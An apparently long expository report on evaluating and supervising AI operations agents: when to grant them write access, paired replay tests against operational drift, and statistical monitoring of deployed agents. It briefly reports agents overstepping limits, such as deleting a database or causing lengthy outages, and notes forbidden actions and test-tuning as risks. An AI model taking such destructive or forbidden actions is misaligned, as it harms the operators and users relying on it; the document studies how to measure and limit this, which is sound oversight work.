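$$t > qD, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{t}{D}.$$

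Permission to act saves perhaps ten minutes per incident, the time a person would need to wake up, read the report and approve the action. ARGUS's users estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults and two to five on routine ones, but a read-only agent would save that time too. If an error causes 13 hours of disruption, as the press reported for Cost Explorer, the agent can cause such an error in at most $10/780$, or 1.3%, of incidents before permission to act loses more time than it saves. At PocketOS's 30 hours, the limit is about 0.6%. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 safe actions, a company would need around 230 consecutive incidents without such an error to support the first limit with 95% confidence, and about 540 for the second, all in a system that had not materially changed.

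Downtime also understates the harm agents can do, because a deleted database counts as no worse than a long interruption. But people cause outages too, so $q$ should be the agent's error rate minus that of the engineers it replaces. No published study compares agents and engineers on the same live incidents.

Tying authority to evidence, as Bilal and colleagues propose, also has a problem. A company that changes its systems every week may never collect the 230 comparable incidents in this calculation. If it applied that standard to every action, its agent would stay read-only indefinitely, and Tane's complaint about slow repairs would be justified.

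But the standard can vary by action. Suppose that when the agent wrongly switches off a feature, someone switches it back on 20 minutes later. The agent could then be wrong almost half the time and still reduce downtime, so a few dozen supervised trials might be enough. This supports what Anthropic's team does with feature switches, as long as the agent's credentials permit nothing else. It also supports the Kiro team's read-only access to cloud accounts, where one bad command could take far longer to undo.

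This makes $D$ as important to review as the agent's accuracy. For example, moving the loyalty points into the checkout's database meant that a mistaken rollback would do far more damage, although it was no more likely to happen. On the day of the move, the team should have removed the agent's permission to roll back on its own.

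## How should an agent be tested for changes that have not happened yet?

A team can withdraw a permission on the day of a change only if it knows that the change matters. For less obvious changes, it has to test beforehand whether they matter. In the basic experiment, the team runs the agent on past incidents as they were, runs it again with one thing altered, and compares the results. The main difficulties are choosing the incidents, separating the effect of the change from chance, and not claiming more than the test environment can support.

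### Choosing the incidents

The team first picks a cutoff date, such as 1 May. It gives the agent only the runbooks, notes and incident reports that existed then, and tests it on later incidents. Without a cutoff, the agent may look up the answer, because the report on a June outage usually names the cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, applies the same rule to every incident. The agent sees the code as it stood just before the fix and some of its earlier history, but nothing later. The researchers also tuned their prompts on a separate, smaller set of incidents.

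The evidence for splitting by time comes from older prediction programs. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, trained programs to predict job failures at Google and disk failures at Backblaze. With a random split, a program trains partly on events that happened later than those it is tested on. The average AUC (0.5 would be guessing) was 0.98 for Google and 0.99 for Backblaze with random splits, but 0.94 and 0.91 with splits by time. The researchers also set aside the later half of the data to check which scores better predicted future performance. On this half, a neural network for the Google jobs scored 0.045 lower than it had with a random split, but only 0.004 lower than with a split by time. One reason is that failure rates change. Backblaze's fell from 0.19% to 0.02% within a year, and a random split exposes the program to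 the later rate during training.

A split by time still leaves near-duplicates. If the checkout's disk filled up ten times after the cutoff, those incidents test much the same skill and should count as one case. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives an idea of how much related cases can inflate a score. A program that predicted which lines of code programmers would remove scored 0.83 when lines added at the same time could appear in both the training and test data. It scored about 0.75 when those lines were kept on one side of the split, and 0.72 when it had to predict forward in time.

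In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random split put network traffic from the same recording session in both the training and test sets. This leak raised the share of attacks that one program detected from 80% to 94%. False alarms also increased, so the program's overall F1 score stayed at 88% and did not reveal the leak.

Recurring incidents make up a large part of the work, so an agent tested on one copy of each will score lower than it would in a normal week. The team can keep one copy of each for the test, record how often that kind of incident occurs, and weight the results by those frequencies to estimate everyday performance.

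People can also leak information from the test data into the system being tested. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data sets on attacks against industrial control systems, warns that ordering data by time does not help if researchers then adjust alarm thresholds on the test data. An engineer who edits the agent's prompt after every look at the test results makes the same mistake. A single cutoff can also give misleading results, for instance if an unusually quiet month follows it. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* therefore recommends using several cutoffs and reporting the spread of results.

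The team has to save incidents before their telemetry expires, and it should save more than the evidence for the cause. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton reports that Datadog's early snapshots contained only signals directly tied to the root cause, and its agent scored better on them than in real investigations. Datadog then added related components, including some that only belonged to the same team or had a similar name, and the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The number of usable cases also fell by 35% because the missing telemetry no longer existed. A weakness of Datadog's method is that the agent helps write the answers it is later graded against, and people review fewer of these answers than they used to.

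### Changing one thing at a time

For each saved incident, the team prepares an unchanged version and a version with one controlled change. Running both is a paired test.

| Change | How to make it at the checkout | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or delayed telemetry | Remove the traces, or hide the latest ten minutes of every metric | All other telemetry |
| Renamed log fields | Rename "duration" to "elapsed" in the saved logs | The values in the field |
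| Outdated runbook | Replace the current version with January's | Everything else the agent can retrieve |
| Altered tool interface | Rename a parameter, or leave an old example in the tool's description | What the tool does |
| Changed topology | Route discount requests through a new cache | The injected fault |
| New model version | Switch the model | The prompt, tools, notes and harness |

Whoever prepares a test change has to check whether it alters the correct answer. Renaming a log field does not change the cause of an outage. Removing the traces may make the cause impossible to establish, and then the agent should stop and say so. Adding a cache can change which repair works, so someone has to try the known repair again.

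Some changes need to be split further. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) separates three kinds of drift in a tool's interface: outdated examples in its description, renamed parameters, and similar tools added beside it. In each case, the tool itself works as before. If each kind is tested separately and the agent calls the tool wrongly, the team knows which part of the interface to repair.

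The test also needs changes that should make no difference. An agent that calls a person whenever anything looks unfamiliar will seem very safe if every change in the test is harmful, and only harmless changes will show its needless calls. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) includes such controls in its benchmark for software that detects outdated agent skills. In 49 pairs nothing changes, and in others the text changes but the skill still works.

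### A worked paired test

Suppose a team replays 100 incidents, once with the current runbook and once with January's. The numbers are invented:

| | Succeeds with the outdated runbook | Fails with the outdated runbook |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the current runbook** | 61 | 12 |
| **Fails with the current runbook** | 3 | 24 |

The success rate falls from 73% to 64%. The team can use McNemar's test to judge whether chance could explain the 9-point fall. The test uses only the discordant cases, which are the 15 incidents that the agent solved with one runbook but not the other.

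If the choice of runbook made no difference, each discordant case would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{0}+\binom{15}{1}+\binom{15}{2}+\binom{15}{3}}{2^{15}} = 2 \times \frac{576}{32768} \approx 0.035.$$

This is below the customary limit of 0.05, so the team has moderately good evidence that the outdated runbook does harm.

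The other 85 incidents don't help show which runbook is better, because each ended the same way with both. If the team added 1,000 easy incidents that the agent solved with either runbook, $p$ would still be 0.035. Only the estimated loss would change, falling from 9 percentage points to less than 1, because the agent would have nine fewer successes out of 1,100 incidents instead of 100.

Pairing, which means running both versions of the agent on the same incidents, makes the test much more sensitive. Some incidents are much harder than others, so an unpaired comparison has to allow for the possibility that one set was harder. If the team treated 73 out of 100 and 64 out of 100 as results from two unrelated sets of incidents, $p$ would be about 0.17, and the team would probably dismiss the fall as chance.

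The exact test is worth the small extra effort here because McNemar's original approximation, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with $b=12$ and $c=3$, gives 5.4 and a $p$ of about 0.02, which overstates the evidence. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares programs that detect machine-written text, uses the exact test whenever there are fewer than 25 discordant cases. This seems a sensible rule for incidents too.

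*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-sided version of the exact test to models compressed to run faster. This version tests only whether the model got worse, and for the runbook it would give a $p$ of about 0.018. A one-sided test is reasonable if the team chose it in advance and would ignore an improvement. But the two-sided test is the safer default, because changes in operations sometimes help unexpectedly. In the RIVA experiment, for instance, an agent detected more faults when its log tool was broken.

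Even a significant result leaves the size of the loss uncertain. The approximate 95% interval for the runbook's effect runs from about 2 to 16 points. Testing all six changes in the table above also raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of the changes matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one $p$ below 0.05 can be as high as $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to about 0.008. The 12-to-3 split would then no longer be significant, but a 13-to-2 split would.

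A high $p$ does not prove that a change is safe, either. If the agent succeeded on six incidents only with the current runbook and on one only with the outdated runbook, $p$ would be 0.125, but the true loss could still be as large as 10 points. To show that a change is harmless, a team has to decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, then test enough incidents to rule out a larger one.

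### Separating drift from chance

Each incident in this example ran once per runbook, so some of the 15 discordant cases were probably due to chance. The McNemar test allows for this, because chance differences should favor each runbook about equally often. They still make a real effect harder to detect and make it risky to draw conclusions from a single incident.

Agents often pass or fail the same task by chance. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 15.5% of programming tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. Its result therefore varied on about 37% of the tasks, although nothing changed between runs.

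A team can measure this variation by running the unchanged version twice and counting the discordant cases. But the count alone is poor evidence of harm. Kübler and colleagues found that an identical rerun of one model changed 1.3% of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and that different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. Two compressed versions of the model each changed about 9%. One was as accurate as the original because its changes in each direction balanced out. The other changed more answers from right to wrong than the reverse and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, a clear loss in a test with more than 25,000 questions.

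Repeated runs reduce the noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison where one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. With repeated runs, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the 95% interval included zero.

The number of repeat runs depends on how small a loss the team wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with 500 programming tasks and the typical variation in their tests, a team needs two runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, nine runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. With 100 incidents, the average score varies more, so a team would need roughly five times as many runs if incidents are as unpredictable as programming tasks.

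Running the agent five times on each of 100 incidents measures its performance on those incidents more precisely, but the repeated runs provide no evidence about other incidents, so the team should not treat them as 500 independent cases. It should instead reduce the runs to one difference per incident, such as a fall from four successes in five to two in five. It can then use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that are not simply right or wrong. The test randomly swaps the "current" and "outdated" labels within incidents thousands of times and counts how often the resulting overall difference is at least as large as the real one.

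To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. In one benchmark, the results for 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed across ten slightly randomised runs. Dropping such questions works well when testing small alterations to a model, but it would be a mistake in a test for operational drift, because the agent may fail an incident it has always solved when a log field's name changes. Incidents that it never solves are safer to drop, because they cannot reveal a decline in its performance.

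### Five kinds of test environment

A paired test can run in very different surroundings, and these determine what its result means. Bilal and colleagues order them by realism:

| Environment | What the agent does | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Answers questions about given logs, tickets or configurations | It knows the subject and can reason about the text in front of it |
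| Replay | Chooses queries and receives recorded results | It looks for the right evidence and stays within its budget |
| Sandbox | Changes a simulator or an isolated copy of the system | Its changes pass the checks and work in the copy |
| Live testbed | Works on a running test system with injected faults | It copes with telemetry that changes as it works, and with noise and failing tools |
| Canary rollout | Makes limited changes to a small part of the real system | It notices when one of its changes does harm, and reverses it in time |

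For the checkout, a fixed question might be what a particular timeout message means. An agent could answer correctly but still fail to find that message among millions of log lines, and a replay would reveal this failure. Even an agent that finds the message and diagnoses the fault could propose a restart that overloads the database, and only an environment that reacts to the restart can reveal that.

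Most of the six changes can be tested in a replay. Testing a changed topology usually requires at least a sandbox, because the recordings come from the old topology. The runbook experiment was also a replay, so it tested only diagnosis. The team cannot use its result to estimate how much damage an agent with an outdated runbook would do if it could also make repairs.

More realistic tests have drawbacks. A live testbed varies from run to run, which makes small effects harder to detect, and a canary rollout puts production systems at risk if the agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting a database. It makes sense to run hundreds of pairs in replay, test the changes that matter in a sandbox or testbed, and reserve canaries for agents that have already done well there. Before a canary test, Bilal and colleagues want the team to specify who approves the change, which measurement triggers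 a rollback and how quickly the agent must respond.

None of the five environments covers a long period by itself. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) proposes a different series of evaluations, which moves from the quality of the agent's text to its evidence, its actions and finally its stability over time. To test stability, a team would have to repeat the same tests for months.

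### Scoring recovery and stopping

Once an agent can act, the share of incidents it solves is no longer enough to evaluate it. Bilal and colleagues illustrate this with two invented examples. In one, an agent rolls out a change to a network's access rules 40 times in an emulator. The canary has a harmful fault in 20 rollouts and is healthy in the other 20. The agent can make up to 12 read calls and has 60 seconds to restore the network.

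If an agent starts a rollback in 18 of the 20 harmful rollouts and 2 of the 20 healthy ones, it has caught 90% of the harmful changes and needlessly reversed 10% of the healthy ones. Its overall rollback rate of $20/40$, or 50%, is a poor score because an agent that tossed a coin would also roll back about half the time, catching about ten harmful changes and reversing about ten healthy ones.

The overall rate can hide drift for the same reason. If engineers renamed the metric that the agent watches, the agent might roll back 12 harmful rollouts and 8 healthy ones. Its overall rate would still be 50%, but it would miss 8 harmful rollouts instead of 2.

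With only 20 rollouts of each kind, even the separate rates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 90% runs from about 68% to 99%. Harmful changes are also much rarer in production than in the test. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts were harmful, this agent would catch 45 and miss five, but it would also reverse 95 healthy ones, so about two thirds of its rollbacks would be unnecessary. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou point out that wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are seldom equally harmful. The unnecessary rollbacks may be acceptable here, because five missed faults could easily do more harm than 95 repeated deployments.

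The team should also record how many rollbacks finished, how long they took and what state they restored, because a rollback can start without the system recovering. Even when the median time is within the 60-second deadline, the slowest few rollbacks may miss it.

The other example measures whether an agent stops when it lacks evidence. It has 100 replayed incidents, 50 with enough evidence to establish the cause and 50 from which the testers have removed a necessary kind of telemetry. The agent stops or calls a person in 42 of the incidents with too little evidence and in 6 of those with enough. Its stop score is

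$$\frac{42}{50} - \frac{6}{50} = 0.84 - 0.12 = 0.72.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. An agent that always stops gets 0, and so does one that never stops.

But quite different agents can have the same score. An agent that stopped in 36 of the 50 incidents with too little evidence and in none of the others would also get 0.72, though it went on without enough evidence 14 times. So would an agent that stopped in all 50 and in 14 of the others, where it could have continued. If the agent can change a live system, most companies would probably prefer the unnecessary stops, so they need to see both rates.

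Someone other than the agent also has to decide which incidents contain enough evidence, because an incident can still contain enough after telemetry is removed. In Cloud-OpsBench's currency-service fault, an agent could find the mismatched labels in two ways. If a tester removed one, an agent that used the other would be right to continue.

Averages across changes can also mislead. An agent that loses nothing under five changes and 30 points under a sixth has an average loss of 5 points, but a company about to make the sixth change faces the 30-point loss. Barton reports that when Datadog tested a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on its full set of cases, some kinds of investigation improved and others got worse. Safety is even less suitable for averaging. Bilal and colleagues argue that better accuracy should never compensate for a forbidden action, so the two should be reported separately.

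### Changes that nobody imagined

A more basic objection is that designers can only test changes they think of. Before October 2025, few people would have thought to test Amazon's DNS software with one Enactor running very slowly during a clean-up. Designers also tend to prefer changes with a clear right answer, which real changes often lack. An agent might therefore pass every test and still fail in its first month of use.

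The team could test the agent on changes from the system's own history, drawing 60 at random from last year's deployment log and testing the agent before and after each. If none of them did harm, the arithmetic used for the 300 safe actions would give a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share of such changes that do. Hand-picked changes cannot support a bound like this, because nobody knows how typical they are. The bound would apply only to changes like those in last year's log, so it would not cover the company's first move to a new cloud provider or emergency repairs that engineers made by hand and never recorded.

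Invented changes can be more varied than real ones. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* includes 174 changes constructed from an LLM's proposals and 107 collected from software registries and changelogs. The constructed changes cover eight types and the collected ones five, perhaps because public records contain only some kinds of change. It seems best to test agents on both and report the results separately.

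Another approach is to test changes in combination, since two that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose January's runbook tells the agent to search the logs for "duration". The search works as long as the field has that name. If engineers rename the field and update the runbook, the search still works. But if they rename the field and the agent gets the old runbook, it finds nothing and may conclude that the checkout is healthy.

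The number of combinations grows quickly. Six changes that can each be on or off give 64 conditions, or 32,000 runs if each condition is tested on 100 incidents five times each. Smaller designs are feasible. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three kinds of instruction on 164 programming problems with five models, for 22,140 evaluations. An operations team could start by switching on all six changes. If the score falls, it can test half of them, then a quarter, until it finds the combination responsible. This shortcut can fail when one change hides the effect of another. Neither the shortcut nor a test of every combination covers changes that nobody thought of.

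The team can also let other people choose the changes. Developers who know the test will tune the agent to it, perhaps unintentionally. Network engineers and database administrators know which changes they plan to make and which past ones caused trouble, so they could prepare some cases and keep them secret until the developers have finished. This would prevent tuning to those cases, but people at the same company may share blind spots, and there is little evidence on how much an independent team would find.

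So the objection still partly holds. The replies can make the list of changes longer and less biased, but not complete. A company can say that its agent withstood certain changes, and should name them. For all other changes, it needs limits that work even if nobody predicted the change, such as a cap on repairs per hour or a rule that suspends write access after two failed repairs.

### What replay cannot show

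Replaying real incidents provides realistic test cases, but the recording contains only the results of what people did. Suppose an engineer restarted the discount service at 10:05 during a past outage, and purchases sped up at 10:07. In the replay, the agent adds two servers to the checkout at 10:03. If it then checks response times, it will see the recorded recovery at 10:07 and may report success, although the extra servers might have achieved nothing. A fair replay must stop showing recorded telemetry once the agent makes a change that would have affected it.

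This mistake can reverse a result. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that choose the picture quality of streamed video. A common way to test a new program is to replay the download speeds recorded under an old one. But those speeds depend partly on the old program, because a connection takes time to speed up, and small, low-quality pieces of video may finish downloading before it does. When the researchers adjusted one program, a replay predicted that its videos would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival program's. When they deployed it, its videos stalled 0.7 times as often.

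CausalSim corrects for this by estimating the hidden conditions, such as the capacity of the connection, that would have been the same under either program. It needs data from a trial that assigned programs to users at random. A company could perhaps choose at random between two safe remedies for a slow checkout, such as switching off a feature or adding a server, but it could hardly do so with database repairs. The method also assumes that the agent's actions do not change the hidden conditions, which is doubtful when a restart empties a cache.

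The alternative is to restore the system and carry out the different action. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for agents in a deterministic environment, one that always responds to the same actions in the same way. It repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every response matches the recorded one. It then substitutes another action and lets the agent continue. It runs five continuations with the new action and five with the original, and uses the difference in success rates to estimate the effect of the substitution.

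The same method can isolate the effect of an outdated memory. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes freezing the environment, inserting an error or a stale value into the agent's record of earlier steps, and comparing how the agent continues with and without the insertion. Researchers must also check whether a run restored without changes behaves like the original. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a faulty restoration for an effect of the stale value.

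It is hard to decide whether a restored system matches the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of rebuilding failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps. The two methods differed greatly under a strict comparison of the printed text, but much less in the final contents of the database. A mismatch in the text may therefore be harmless, but two runs with identical databases can still differ in hidden state that a later command needs.

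A live checkout is not deterministic, because customers arrive at different moments, machines respond at different speeds, and restoring a database does not restore the caches in front of it. For repairs, a team therefore has to repeat both actions many times in a sandbox or testbed and compare the averages. The team also has to keep that copy up to date with the real system. If it built the sandbox in March and has not updated it since, a test in June measures how the agent would repair the March version of the checkout.

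## How can an operator detect that a deployed agent has become less reliable?

Testing in advance covers only the changes a team anticipated. To catch the rest, the team has to monitor the agent at work, most obviously by tracking how often it is right.

### Why a decline is hard to see

An agent can post a diagnosis within minutes, but an engineer may need days or weeks to confirm it. Many incidents never get a confirmed cause, for example when restarting a service clears the symptoms and nobody investigates further. The incidents that people do explain are probably easier than average, so a success rate based on them can stay high while the agent gets worse at the difficult ones.

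Serious failures are too rare for an operator to detect a drop in reliability by counting them. Suppose the chance that an agent does something destructive triples, from 0.1% to 0.3% per incident. A team with 240 incidents a year would still have about an even chance of seeing no such failure all year.

People also hide an agent's mistakes by correcting them. If an engineer reads a wrong diagnosis but finds and fixes the real cause, the records show an incident resolved in good time. An agent could make twice as many mistakes without making outages noticeably longer, because the engineers would do the extra work.

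The grading may have drifted too. If a repair counts as successful when the alert clears, and someone has raised the alert's threshold, some failed repairs will now count as successes. Similarly, if a team uses an LLM to grade diagnoses and a provider update makes that LLM five points more lenient, a ten-point fall in the agent's score will look like a five-point fall.

### How long the outcomes take

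Suppose a team knows that its agent has been right in 80% of incidents, and the true rate falls to 70%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the number of judged incidents it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.658+0.386}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 109.$$

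The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The result depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Judged incidents needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | About six weeks |
| 70% | 109 | More than five months |
| 75% | 419 | Almost two years |

The agent would be wrong in about 33 of those 109 incidents instead of 22. Any delay in confirming causes adds to the five months.

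The calculation also assumes that the team knows the 80% exactly. If the figure comes from 100 replayed incidents, as in the checkout example, it could easily be off by several points. Even an unlimited number of new incidents would then give the team only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the fall. With equal samples from before and after, the team would need about 231 incidents in each.

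A very large operation faces almost no delay. Lenovo's agent handled about 200 incidents a day, so its engineers could have collected 109 confirmed outcomes in little more than half a day. Most teams have far fewer incidents, so they need either a more efficient test or signals that arrive sooner.

### Checking every week without constant false alarms

If a team runs an ordinary 5% test every week during a five-month wait for a result, its risk of a false alarm rises above 5%, because that figure applies to a single test on a sample whose size the team fixed in advance. A team that runs a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. With twenty batches the chance is about 25%, and if the team keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

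*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeating an ordinary test at every new score, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry, raises false alarms. The scores came from LLM judges rating chat answers and text summaries. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with chat answers and 67% of runs with summaries. When something did change, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs with chat answers and 10 of 60 runs with summaries.

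Sequential tests allow repeated looks. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the agent is still right 80% of the time. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. After each judged incident, it multiplies the money by the probability of that result for an agent at 70%, divided by the probability for an agent at 80%. A success multiplies the money by $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$ and a failure by $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$. If the agent really is still at 80%, the bet is fair:

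$$0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 1.$$

A player who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. The team can therefore check the total after every incident, raise an alarm at 20 units, and keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. If the agent was already at 70% when the betting began, the total reaches 20 units after about 110 incidents on average. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) relates its version of this method to a test that Wald published in 1945.

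The bet is slower to detect a decline that follows a long good period. While the agent is at 80%, the team slowly loses money, and after 100 incidents it typically has about 0.08 units left. If the agent then gets worse, the team needs about 90 incidents just to get back to 1 unit.

A control chart, which tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit, can avoid this. In the type called CUSUM, the balance never falls below 1:

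$$M_t = \max(1,\ M_{t-1} \times r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is 0.875 after a success and 1.5 after a failure. With an alarm at 20, this chart detects the fall to 70% after about 80 incidents on average. In exchange, the team gives up the lifetime guarantee and gets a false alarm about once every 800 incidents. At 20 incidents a month, that means four months to detect the fall and more than three years between false alarms. With an alarm at 5, detection takes about 35 incidents, but a false alarm comes every 125 incidents or so, which is about twice a year.

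Li compared a betting test with a carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart. When a new version of the judge scored slightly more leniently, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs with chat answers and 83% of runs with summaries. The Page–Hinkley test detected it in 8% and 40%, respectively. Both tests rarely raised false alarms. Each run had hundreds of scores, so a team with 20 incidents a month is unlikely to get similar detection rates.

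A test is of little help if the team monitors the wrong measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure chosen in advance may have little or no power to detect the change that occurs. For example, an agent could lose the ability to diagnose DNS faults while its overall success rate hardly moved. When quality fell mildly on a single topic in one of Li's experiments, a monitor of the overall average never detected the fall, but separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors are harder for a small team to use, because 20 incidents a month split evenly over five kinds of fault leaves only four of each.

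### Changes in the inputs

Many detectors compare recent inputs with older ones, because inputs arrive before outcomes and don't need labels. *McUDI* does this for programs that predict disk and computing job failures. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test for whether a measurement's distribution has changed. The test also detects changes in measurements that hardly affect the predictions, so *McUDI* applies it only to the most influential measurements, which for disks are 7 of the 19.

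A period counted as drift if the predictor's error rate had changed significantly. McUDI caught 69% of the drifts in the disk data and 82% in the job data. But it also raised false alarms in 56% of the disk periods without drift and 99% of such job periods, so on the job data it signaled drift nearly all the time. The paper swaps the usual meanings of sensitivity and specificity, which makes these results easy to misread. Retraining the predictors only after an alarm required about 6% fewer labels for disks and 9% fewer for jobs than retraining every period.

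The disk alarms also mattered less than their number suggests. Retraining a disk predictor every week gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.90 without retraining. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless changes like these should not trigger costly intervention. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's errors have become unacceptable, rather than whether its data have changed.

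Under concept shift, monitoring the inputs can miss a change completely, because the same messages can appear as often as before but indicate different faults. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents CDSeer, a detector that uses a few expert labels. CDSeer groups recent records by similarity and asks an expert to label one record from each group. It spreads these labels to neighbouring records, trains a second model on the labelled records, and raises an alarm when the second model disagrees with the deployed one unusually often.

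Pham and colleagues tested a detector called CDSeer at the telecom company Ericsson on a month of router data, in which equipment upgrades had twice changed the signs of coming congestion. CDSeer found both changes. About 71% of its alarms were correct, and it needed labels for 0.6% of the records. An earlier detector, ECHO, also found both, but only 14% of its alarms were correct and it needed labels for 48% of the records. Two changes are limited evidence of how well a detector works. In data on job failures at Google, nobody knew the true dates of the changes, so the reference was another detector's alarms. By that measure, CDSeer found about 36% of the changes, and 18% of its alarms were correct.

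*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested a drift detector on the Dutch bank ING's forecasts of how much processing power and memory its servers would need. The study followed 16 series of measurements from eight machines for about nine months. It compared monthly retraining with retraining only after a drift alarm, which came from a control chart of how much each series had changed. Waiting for an alarm reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts improved for seven series, stayed the same for one and got worse for eight, mostly by small amounts, but the error for one machine's memory rose by 19.2%. This machine had short, sudden changes, and after each alarm the detector could not detect further drift until it had collected enough new data for comparison. An agent's monitor could have the same weakness if a company deploys twice in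 one week.

None of these three studies involved an LLM agent. McUDI needs a fixed list of measurements and a predictor that shows which ones it uses, whereas an agent chooses its own queries. The nearest equivalent would be to monitor what the agent's tools and instructions depend on, such as log field names, the share of requests with a trace, and alert wording. A change in one of these shows where to retest, but not whether the agent has got worse.

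### Assumptions in written procedures

A program can also check an agent's procedures before an incident occurs. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* introduces SkillGuard, a detector that does this for stored skills. An LLM reads a skill, lists the web addresses, software versions, settings and similar details it mentions, and decides which ones the skill depends on. SkillGuard then checks only those, so it would check a version number in an installation command but not the same number in a comment.

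In tests on DriftBench, the researchers' own benchmark, SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, including 250 in which a value in the text had changed harmlessly. The 95% upper confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is about 0.6%. Simple probes, which checked every address and version they found, had a false-alarm rate of 40% and caught 30% of the real changes. SkillGuard caught 76% with the best LLM and 24% with the worst.

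In this test, SkillGuard received a description of each change and only had to work out whether the skill depended on it. In a harder test, it had to find the changes itself by checking 49 real skills against public sources such as software registries. It flagged 12 of the 22 outdated skills, as well as two that the researchers had listed as current but that proved on closer inspection to be outdated.

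A company could use the same method on its runbooks, for example to find those that still use a log field's old name. It would have to give the program access to the current names, because no public registry lists them. SkillGuard checks the documents that agents use, not their work, so these results do not show how many wrong diagnoses an outdated skill would cause.

### Changes in the evidence trace

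An agent may call its tools 30 times in one investigation, which gives a team with 20 incidents a month 600 tool results but only 20 outcomes. The team has enough tool results to notice within days if the share of log searches that return nothing jumps from 5% to 40% after a deployment. It can also watch for more retries, longer investigations, tools the agent has stopped using, and diagnoses that cite less evidence.

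A trace can look normal even when the agent is wrong. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes an agent that should reschedule a medical appointment without giving up the old slot until it has a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, even though the calls were in the wrong order. Similarly, an operations agent can run a plausible set of queries, wrongly blame the discount service, and leave a trace that looks just as normal.

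Traces are also difficult to turn into reliable statistics. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested eight models on arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. The models often replaced a wrong result with the right one without using the calculator again, so a program that counted repeat calls recorded no check. When people reviewed the automatic labels, those for whether the model had verified a result were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models that often rechecked the calculator in arithmetic never did so in a chemistry task. A fall in the number of checks may therefore just mean that the agent has handled different kinds of incidents.

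Logged tool results have exposed faulty data in at least one deployed LLM agent. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. An LLM originally wrote new code for each query, but the team replaced this with a library of fixed tools that always return the same result for the same input. The software logs the version, input and output of every call, and another agent reviews the logs in batches.

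The tools exposed three problems in the data:

- A field had one data type in the test system and another in production. Newly written code had silently adapted to this, but the fixed tool failed with the same error each time.
- A data source reported all events so far, although the procedure asked for current ones. The reviewing agent noticed that the tool said "yes" too often.
- Another source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. The reviewing agent noticed that the logged values had shifted.

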